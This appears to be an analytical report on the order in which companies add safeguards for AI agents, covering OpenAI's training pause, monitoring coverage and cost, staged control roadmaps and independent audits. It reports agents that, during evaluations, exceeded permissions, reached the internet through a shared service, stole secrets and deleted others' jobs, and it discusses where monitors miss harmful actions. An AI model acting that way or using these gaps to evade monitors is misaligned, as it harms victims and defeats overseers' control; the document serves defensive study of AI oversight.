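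Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" cybersecurity capability, a threshold at which its safety policy called for a pause. The events of August therefore can't show how much the Hugging Face incident alone would have changed.

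This sequence is close to a monotone rollout. Stopping the work lowered risk at once, and each workload had to meet new conditions before it added to exposure again. The sequence resembles the best order in the earlier worked example, which began with limits, but OpenAI adopted it only after the harm. OpenAI also reports great expense and delays to its research. Isolating the evaluations properly in the spring would probably have cost less.

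A pause is less disruptive when few people depend on the system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving limited internal access to a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed, paused access, and used the failures to design new tests. Limiting access kept exposure low while OpenAI learned what to look for.

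### Which runs now need a monitor

OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on selected workloads but now has a rule based on capability. It requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools on 7 August, when it decided that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

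The model behind most of the Hugging Face incident was comparable in scale to Sol, so the new rule would probably have covered it. A rule like this is also easier to check than a list of risky projects, because any run without a monitor breaks it.

The weakness of tying requirements to a model's assessed capabilities is that the right requirement doesn't apply until somebody has assessed the model. Astra was just as capable before OpenAI made its decision on 7 August. A safer default would be to put every new model under the strictest requirement until tests show that a less strict one is enough. This would waste some computing power on weak models, but a strong model may be most dangerous in the weeks before anyone knows how strong it is.

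### Thirty minutes to alert, thirty to decide

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

The second half of this rule, which requires a pause when staff are uncertain, may matter more than the first, because on 27 June the default was to continue and staff saw no need to stop. OpenAI is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, so that stopping one would not depend on a person being awake.

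The two periods total up to an hour, and the first begins only when the monitor detects something. An hour would have been enough time to intervene at several points in July. About 19 hours passed between an agent's discovery of exposed Hugging Face passwords and the first theft of secrets from Hugging Face's servers. On 19 July, agents were reading OpenAI's secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. A 30-minute limit starting at that alert would have stopped the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before that.

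An hour is far too long for irreversible actions, which would still need blocking or human approval. The 30 minutes is also a target, not a measured result, so a company that copies the rule should time it in drills.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the monitored inference (running the models). The figure varies substantially between workloads and excludes the salaries of the people who answer alerts.

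A company with a fixed amount of computing power can run about 17% less agent work if it monitors everything at this rate. If it monitors only the quarter of agent computing where agents have the most dangerous access, the reduction is about 5%. Starting with that quarter is reasonable, as long as the company chooses it by what agents could reach if their sandbox failed.

Monitoring would use more computing power without a lightweight first check. In the August design, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power. If a thorough review used as much computing power as the agent's own work, reviewing everything would add 100%. With a first check that uses 2% and passes on 5% of the work, monitoring would add only 7%.

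These savings come with lower recall. If the first check flags 80% of harmful actions and the thorough review confirms 90% of those, the system catches 72%. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 80%. A company that has installed both stages should therefore look for harmful actions that the first stage missed before it pays for a better second stage.

### October: several layers and a check on what they miss

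OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system in more detail. Probes first monitor the model's internal activity. Another model then reviews the flagged work, an agent investigates it, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It also audits current internal traffic, including random samples of unflagged activity.

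The random checks matter because each later layer receives only what an earlier one passes on. They also take little enough work that a company can start them before it has a monitor, as soon as it has logs and someone to read a sample.

Random checks can reveal common failures, but they can't rule out rare ones. If reviewers check 1,000 random sessions out of a million unflagged ones and find no harm, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% are harmful, which could still mean nearly 3,000 harmful sessions. Planted test cases are better for rare, serious failures.

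By the end of 2026, OpenAI was describing different safeguards for different stages of a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* outlines containment in sandboxes during research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treated the monitoring of training and of internal deployment separately, which makes it harder for good coverage of one to hide poor coverage of the other.

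### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's coverage of coding agents may have been the best in the industry. In March, a commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents* on the forum LessWrong thought that other AI companies were doing worse on resources, coverage and capability. The commenter gave no figures, but the little that other companies have published is consistent with this impression.

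| Company | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 99.9% | Share of internal coding traffic in March |
| Anthropic | Roughly half, and 0.2% | Shares of text from common agent software and of another class of internal traffic, for one monitor |
| Google | One million | Coding-agent tasks reviewed by a prototype |

These figures don't support a ranking. Anthropic's figures describe one monitor, and other monitors may cover some of the same traffic. Google has reviewed a million tasks, which could be most of its agents' work or a small part of it. Its AI lab has also published a staged roadmap for safeguards. The public evidence about Meta concerns an incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Meta and Anthropic also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during evaluations.

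Serious incidents at three companies began in evaluations. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because a test of dangerous abilities tends to combine a strong model and a harmful task with weaker safeguards, which is a good reason to give evaluations higher priority. Evaluations may also be overrepresented among known incidents, since a company has to tell an outside victim about a break-in but might never notice an agent that quietly damaged the company's own code.

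Anthropic responded to the August pause by saying that its guardrails prevent the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outsiders can do little to check this claim, and the gaps Anthropic has admitted in its delayed monitoring are a reason to doubt it.

In October Anthropic decided to remove live internet access from its internal evaluations. This permission limit will make some evaluations less realistic, and tasks that need the web will have to use stored copies of pages. OpenAI now similarly limits high-risk research workloads to a cached internet service, available only for specific workflows.

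Both companies had believed that the agents in their summer incidents were cut off from the internet. Anthropic's partner had left a connection open by mistake, which a simple test would have found. Before each run, a script inside the sandbox tries to reach a harmless outside address, and the evaluation does not start if the script succeeds. OpenAI's sandbox would have passed that test because its direct connections were closed and the agents reached the internet through a shared service. To catch this kind of failure, a company would have to list every service the sandbox can reach, remove those the evaluation doesn't need, and set an alarm for unexpected outbound traffic from the rest.

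## Published plans: staged safeguards proposed for AI agents

In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, published a plan that ties a series of safeguards to model capability. OpenAI has since begun requiring a monitor for any model above a set level of capability, and researchers have proposed several other orders for adopting safeguards. There is almost no record of how these plans work in practice, but one can test them on paper by asking what an organisation would have in place if it stopped halfway through each plan.

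### Google DeepMind: safeguards that rise with capability

Shah and Flynn assign a model a Detection level, from D1 to D4, based on its ability to evade detection, and a Prevention and Response level, from R1 to R3, based on its ability to carry out an attack. According to *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, a forum post that reproduces the plan's executive summary, the levels contain 15 measures. Current models need the less demanding ones, such as a monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought and alerts sent after the agent has acted. More capable models would need real-time access control, inspection of the model's internal activity, and dedicated infrastructure for shutting agents down.

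The diagram in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* shows alerts first on the response ladder, then access control, then shutdown. Both ladders in the diagram build on sandboxes and other ordinary security measures, and people review what Google's prototype monitor flags. A company that stopped at the bottom of both ladders would therefore have some limits, a monitor and reviewers, and would be safer than before. Without those ordinary measures, following the response ladder in order would mean installing the monitor before the limits, which was the worse order in the earlier worked example.

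Little of this was public a year earlier. For its 2025 indicators, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for published plans to control misaligned AI at eight companies. It found an early sketch without technical details at DeepMind, and no public plan at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Z.ai did say in a survey that it could roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours, had run a live emergency drill in the past year and kept a round-the-clock duty roster. Nobody outside Z.ai seems to have checked this, but if it is true, Z.ai had sensibly started with people who respond to incidents. The indicators mostly record what companies disclosed, so some companies may have had safeguards they didn't publish.

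### When the trigger is late

The main argument for capability triggers is cost. More capable models need more expensive controls, and a company that applied all 15 measures to every model would pay for protection its weaker models don't need. A trigger also sets a deadline that is harder for managers to postpone than a calendar date such as the third quarter, because the safeguard must be working before a new model starts.

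Under this kind of staged plan, a company's risk can rise even if it removes no safeguards. Suppose its monitor cuts expected harm from 100 to 50. The company then stops adding safeguards but adopts a stronger model, which raises the expected harm before monitoring to 150. The new model also evades the monitor more often, so the monitor removes only a quarter of that harm, leaving 112.5. The roadmap is a monotone rollout only if a company that stops upgrading its safeguards also stops upgrading its models.

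A company can have the same problem without deciding to stop if it measures capability late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, by which time the developer's own staff may have used it for a long time. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they are working against their developers, also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and if the result understates the model's abilities, the model would be placed on too low a level.

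A company can add safeguards before a result confirms that the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose the next level of safeguards costs 2 units a month and would prevent 6 units a month of expected harm if the model has crossed, but none if it hasn't. Installing that level is worthwhile once the chance that the model has crossed exceeds one in three. For severe harms, a much lower chance would justify acting.

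Capability triggers also suit deliberate attacks better than accidents, because an agent needs no special ability to delete the wrong database. Google's experience supports this. Shah and Flynn write that data from the prototype helped Google build a live monitor for another agent, Gemini Spark, so that it could respond in real time to problems such as unintentional data deletion. For harm like this, a company should choose between delayed review and blocking based on whether it could undo the action, regardless of the model's capability level.

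### Permission as the trigger

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) assigns each agent one of five levels according to what the organisation authorises it to do, not what it is technically able to do. The higher levels replace supervision at runtime with rules set in advance and, eventually, delegated authority. Most real applications should stay within the lowest three. Basing levels on authorisation avoids late measurement, because an organisation can look up what it has authorised without running a test and assign the level before the agent starts work.

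Agents sometimes exceed their permissions. OpenAI hadn't authorised the agents in its July evaluation to use the open internet, so a level based on permission alone would have understated the danger. A company could work out both levels for each agent and apply the stricter one.

A more demanding proposal, *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), lets no agent act until the organisation has verified five prerequisites, including a catalogue of signed policies and an enforcement point on every path an agent could use to act. Until then, agents can only observe and make proposals. Before ending this phase, the organisation looks for any action by an agent or unknown source in the records of the systems it wants to protect. This is a good check because it doesn't depend on the agents' own logs.

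A company that ran out of money after this phase would be safe, with most of its remaining risk coming from people who carry out bad proposals. But a company whose agents already do useful work would have to switch them off first, and few would agree to that. The plan is more realistic for a company that has no agents yet, or for a new use such as letting agents make payments.

### SARC: does the gate belong first?

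In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes a four-level ladder for organisations that can't install a full set of runtime controls at once. Besanson intends each level to be a coherent partial implementation and recommends the ladder as a sequence, not as a maturity model. SARC is a design for enforcing rules while an agent works. Its hard constraints forbid an action, its soft constraints limit something over time, such as total spending, and its escalation constraints send an action to a person for a decision.

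| Level | What it adds | What a company still lacks if it stops there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A gate that checks hard constraints before each action, and a record of every action | Protection against harm that no hard constraint describes |
| 2 | An auditor that checks completed actions, and soft constraints | A set route from the auditor's findings to a person |
| 3 | A monitor that watches actions in progress, escalation constraints, and a route to human decision-makers | Rules that carry over from one agent to another |
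| 4 | Controls for agents that direct other agents | – |

The gate is a strong candidate for the first step because it stops an action before it causes harm and works when nobody is watching. Besanson tested it in a simulation of a purchasing agent that handled 1,000 orders per run. An average of 26.8 forbidden orders per run went through with only an audit after the fact, compared with none with a perfect gate. This comparison doesn't prove much, since an audit can't stop an order that has already gone out.

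The results for an imperfect gate are more useful. When the rules missed 10% of forbidden orders and the enforcement system failed 5% of the time, an average of 3.66 forbidden orders went through, close to the 3.9 given by 26.8 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95). The remaining violations should depend on both enforcement faults and the number of attempts, because an agent that attempts twice as many forbidden orders will get about twice as many through. Besanson, however, concludes that they depend on enforcement faults rather than on how often agents have the opportunity to break a rule. Agents would have to attempt about seven times as many forbidden orders to cancel the gate's whole benefit.

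The gate should therefore come first for actions that a company can define in advance and route through one checkpoint. Deleting the production database is easy to prohibit with a rule, but writing a test that hides a fault is harder to define, so catching it takes a monitor or a reviewer. The simulation's figures aren't forecasts for a real purchasing department, because the simulation deliberately gave the agent a goal that conflicted with the rules and didn't include attempts to manipulate the agent.

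Level 2 is less convincing as a stopping point. In the simulation, its auditor slowed spending automatically and cut overspending by 89.5% compared with a system that only enforced fixed rules, but any finding that calls for human judgement has no set route to a person until Level 3. This repeats the mistake of installing a monitor before assigning people to respond to it. A company should name someone to receive the findings as part of Level 2. It should also budget for Level 3, because the simulation produced 160 escalations per 1,000 orders, or 16 hours of work at Besanson's estimate of six minutes each.

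SARC handles a shortage of responders well. In a sample specification, purchases of €50,000 or more wait for a manager's decision, and the system refuses them if nobody answers within ten minutes. If nobody is on call, the company loses some purchases but doesn't let a dangerous one through. A company can therefore safely adopt approval rules like this before it has a full staff of responders, unlike alerts about completed actions.

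Leaving multi-agent controls until Level 4 is reasonable only if agents can't start other agents before then. In the Anthropic incident in which an agent deleted other people's jobs, the original agent had started other agents with their permission checks switched off. A company at Level 1 could forbid agents from starting other agents.

### Shadow mode, then enforcement from the inside out

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes a six-phase sequence for banks and other regulated companies whose agents write code. The company installs monitoring and record-keeping before it gives agents permission to deploy anything. It then runs a classification system in shadow mode and compares the results with human judgement. The system sorts coding tasks by regulatory impact, closeness to customers, reversibility and data sensitivity.

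Enforcement begins with internal tools, where agents deploy code automatically and the company monitors the results. It then extends to code that affects customers, where a person must approve each deployment. Next come strategic functions such as credit approval, where a person must also approve the agent's approach before it writes any code. In the last phase, the company adjusts the categories based on experience.

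Shadow mode is a sensible early step here because nobody relies on the classification yet, but it has to run long enough to measure how often the system misses strategic tasks. Kang's central estimate is that 10% of tasks are strategic. If a company checks 300 tasks and the system recognises all 30 strategic ones, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 3,000 tasks.

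A shadow run might also expose a flaw in the published procedure. Under Kang's principle, uncertain cases go to the strictest category, but the procedure sends customer-facing tasks to the middle category before checking for uncertainty. A change to a banking app that might also affect credit approval would therefore get the middle level of oversight. Checking for uncertainty earlier would fix this.

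Starting enforcement with internal tools makes sense if agents are allowed to work on each kind of code only once its oversight is ready. A company that stops halfway then has no agents working on credit approval. If agents already work on all of the code, a company that follows this order addresses the worst harms last.

Suppose expected harm per quarter is 5 from internal tools, 25 from customer-facing code and 70 from strategic code, and oversight removes 60% of each. Covering them in that order lowers the total from 100 to 97, then 82, then 40. The reverse order lowers it to 58, then 43, then 40. Risk falls at every step in both orders, but a company that stops after one step is left with 97 if it started with internal tools and 58 if it started with strategic code.

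Kang's own estimates suggest that companies could start with strategic code without losing much speed overall. The strictest oversight cuts the speed of that work to 55% of normal, but since it applies to only 10% of tasks, overall speed falls by 4.5%. These figures rest on assumptions because Kang had no data from real deployments. A company that wants to practise on internal tools first could block agents from strategic code in the meantime.

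Kang's rule for relaxing oversight also seems too lenient. A kind of task can move to a less strict category after 20 consecutive deployments without a problem, if reviewers reject fewer than 5% and the compliance team agrees. Even if one deployment in ten caused a problem, the chance of 20 clean ones in a row would be about 12%.

### Maturity models for agents

Several groups have published maturity models for AI agents or for the organisations that use them. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) reviews these models and proposes its own, which rates a single released version of an agent from 0 to 7 "stripes". The table lists some of the models and the evidence behind them.

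| Model | What it rates | How anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Maturity Compass | An agent | No independent validation found |
| MLCommons Agentic Product Maturity Ladder | An agent product, task by task | Still a prototype |
| AI Codebase Maturity Model | How a codebase supports AI-assisted development | One practitioner's report on four months of use |
| AI-ZTMM | An organisation's control over its agents | Expert review and a check against known attack cases, but no use in an organisation |
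| Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model | An organisation's governance of agents | Simulation only |
| AgentStripes | One release of an agent | Repeated ratings of 30 public agents |

None of these tests compares an organisation's level with the harm that followed. Naik and colleagues also found no agent model whose developers had reported whether two assessors would assign the same level, though this is much easier to check.

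Naik and colleagues checked whether AgentStripes gives consistent results, using AI models as the assessors. When the assessors saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 agents got the same result, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence changed. The level therefore depended heavily on which files the assessors saw. They say that their levels aren't yet validated, and they changed some of the rules after seeing the first results.

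AgentStripes does contain two ideas a company could use now. First, it rates the quality of a safeguard separately from the strength of the evidence for it, and an agent can't get more than two stripes until its safety behaviours have worked in actual runs. Second, when assessors can't check a requirement, they report a range of levels and use the lower end as the headline. A company that applied these rules to its own safeguards would give a response team little credit while it existed only in a written plan, and more once it had stopped a test action in a drill.

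*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) gives the weakest part of an organisation's governance more than half the weight in its score. This suits complementary safeguards better than SAMM's average does. But all 35 public deployments scored in the paper fell in the lowest band, so nobody can yet test whether deployments in higher bands are safer.

### Why a simulation can't settle it

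Telukunta and colleagues also summarise the evidence for the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model. In its simulation, higher maturity is linked to fewer risk incidents and less "sprawl" (agents and permissions that nobody tracks).

Suppose a programmer assumes that organisations at level 1 have an average of 10 incidents a year and that each further level reduces this by 20%. In a simulation of 10,000 organisations, those at level 5 will average about 4.1 incidents a year, and the difference from level 1 will be highly statistically significant. If the programmer had instead assumed a 10% increase for each level, organisations at level 5 would average about 14.6. Simulating more organisations only gives a more precise estimate of whatever the programmer assumed.

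A simulation is informative when its assumptions come from outside evidence and don't include its result. Lychev and colleagues, for example, didn't program their internet simulation to make some networks less safe, but some became less safe. An equivalent study of agent maturity would separately measure how quickly teams answer alerts and how much access managers grant at each level, then simulate the resulting incidents. This would still be weaker evidence than records of real incidents before and after organisations moved up a level.

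### Who checks that a stage is complete

A company that has promised to reach a certain stage has an incentive to claim that it has reached it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test six claims about the companies' monitoring. The first, coverage, is that monitors run wherever the company uses agents internally. Later claims include that the monitors would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted.

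Starting with coverage makes sense, but the proposal excludes sandboxes and blocking by design. A company could satisfy all six claims and still have poor permission limits, so evaluators would need to check those limits separately.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of this kind of access in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's agent monitoring. The tests revealed several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that could have left some agent traffic unmonitored. METR considered that weakness very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems, and a coverage figure alone would not have revealed it to an outsider.

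Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators check whether monitors cover consequential activity, whether they flag harmful behaviour reliably, and whether people review and escalate the flags properly. These three checks correspond closely to coverage, recall and timely response. They also recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would reduce late measurement. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

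The value of these commitments will depend on their terms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. During METR's investigation at OpenAI in the summer, the evaluators couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

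In November, Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell what Apollo couldn't examine. But the pilot mainly tests whether models try to undermine the controls on them, so it won't necessarily show what share of OpenAI's agent activity is monitored.

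Most companies that use agents will never host evaluators like these, but they can use internal auditors, who report to the board instead of to the team they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models from audits of the systems around them, such as logging, monitoring and incident response. The system audits rely mostly on ordinary IT audit skills, and their results go out of date more slowly. In-house auditors may not be independent enough, so Gomez and colleagues discuss mixed teams in which an internal head of audit works with outside specialists.

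Auditors could check a coverage claim without special tools by picking agent sessions at random from the company's computing bills and looking for each one in the monitor's records. If they sampled 300 sessions and found them all, they could be about 95% confident that the monitor covered at least 99% of sessions. Supporting a claim of 99.9% would take about 3,000 sessions. The sample has to come from the bills, not from the monitor's own records. The auditors should also sample agents with dangerous access separately to help estimate harm-weighted coverage.
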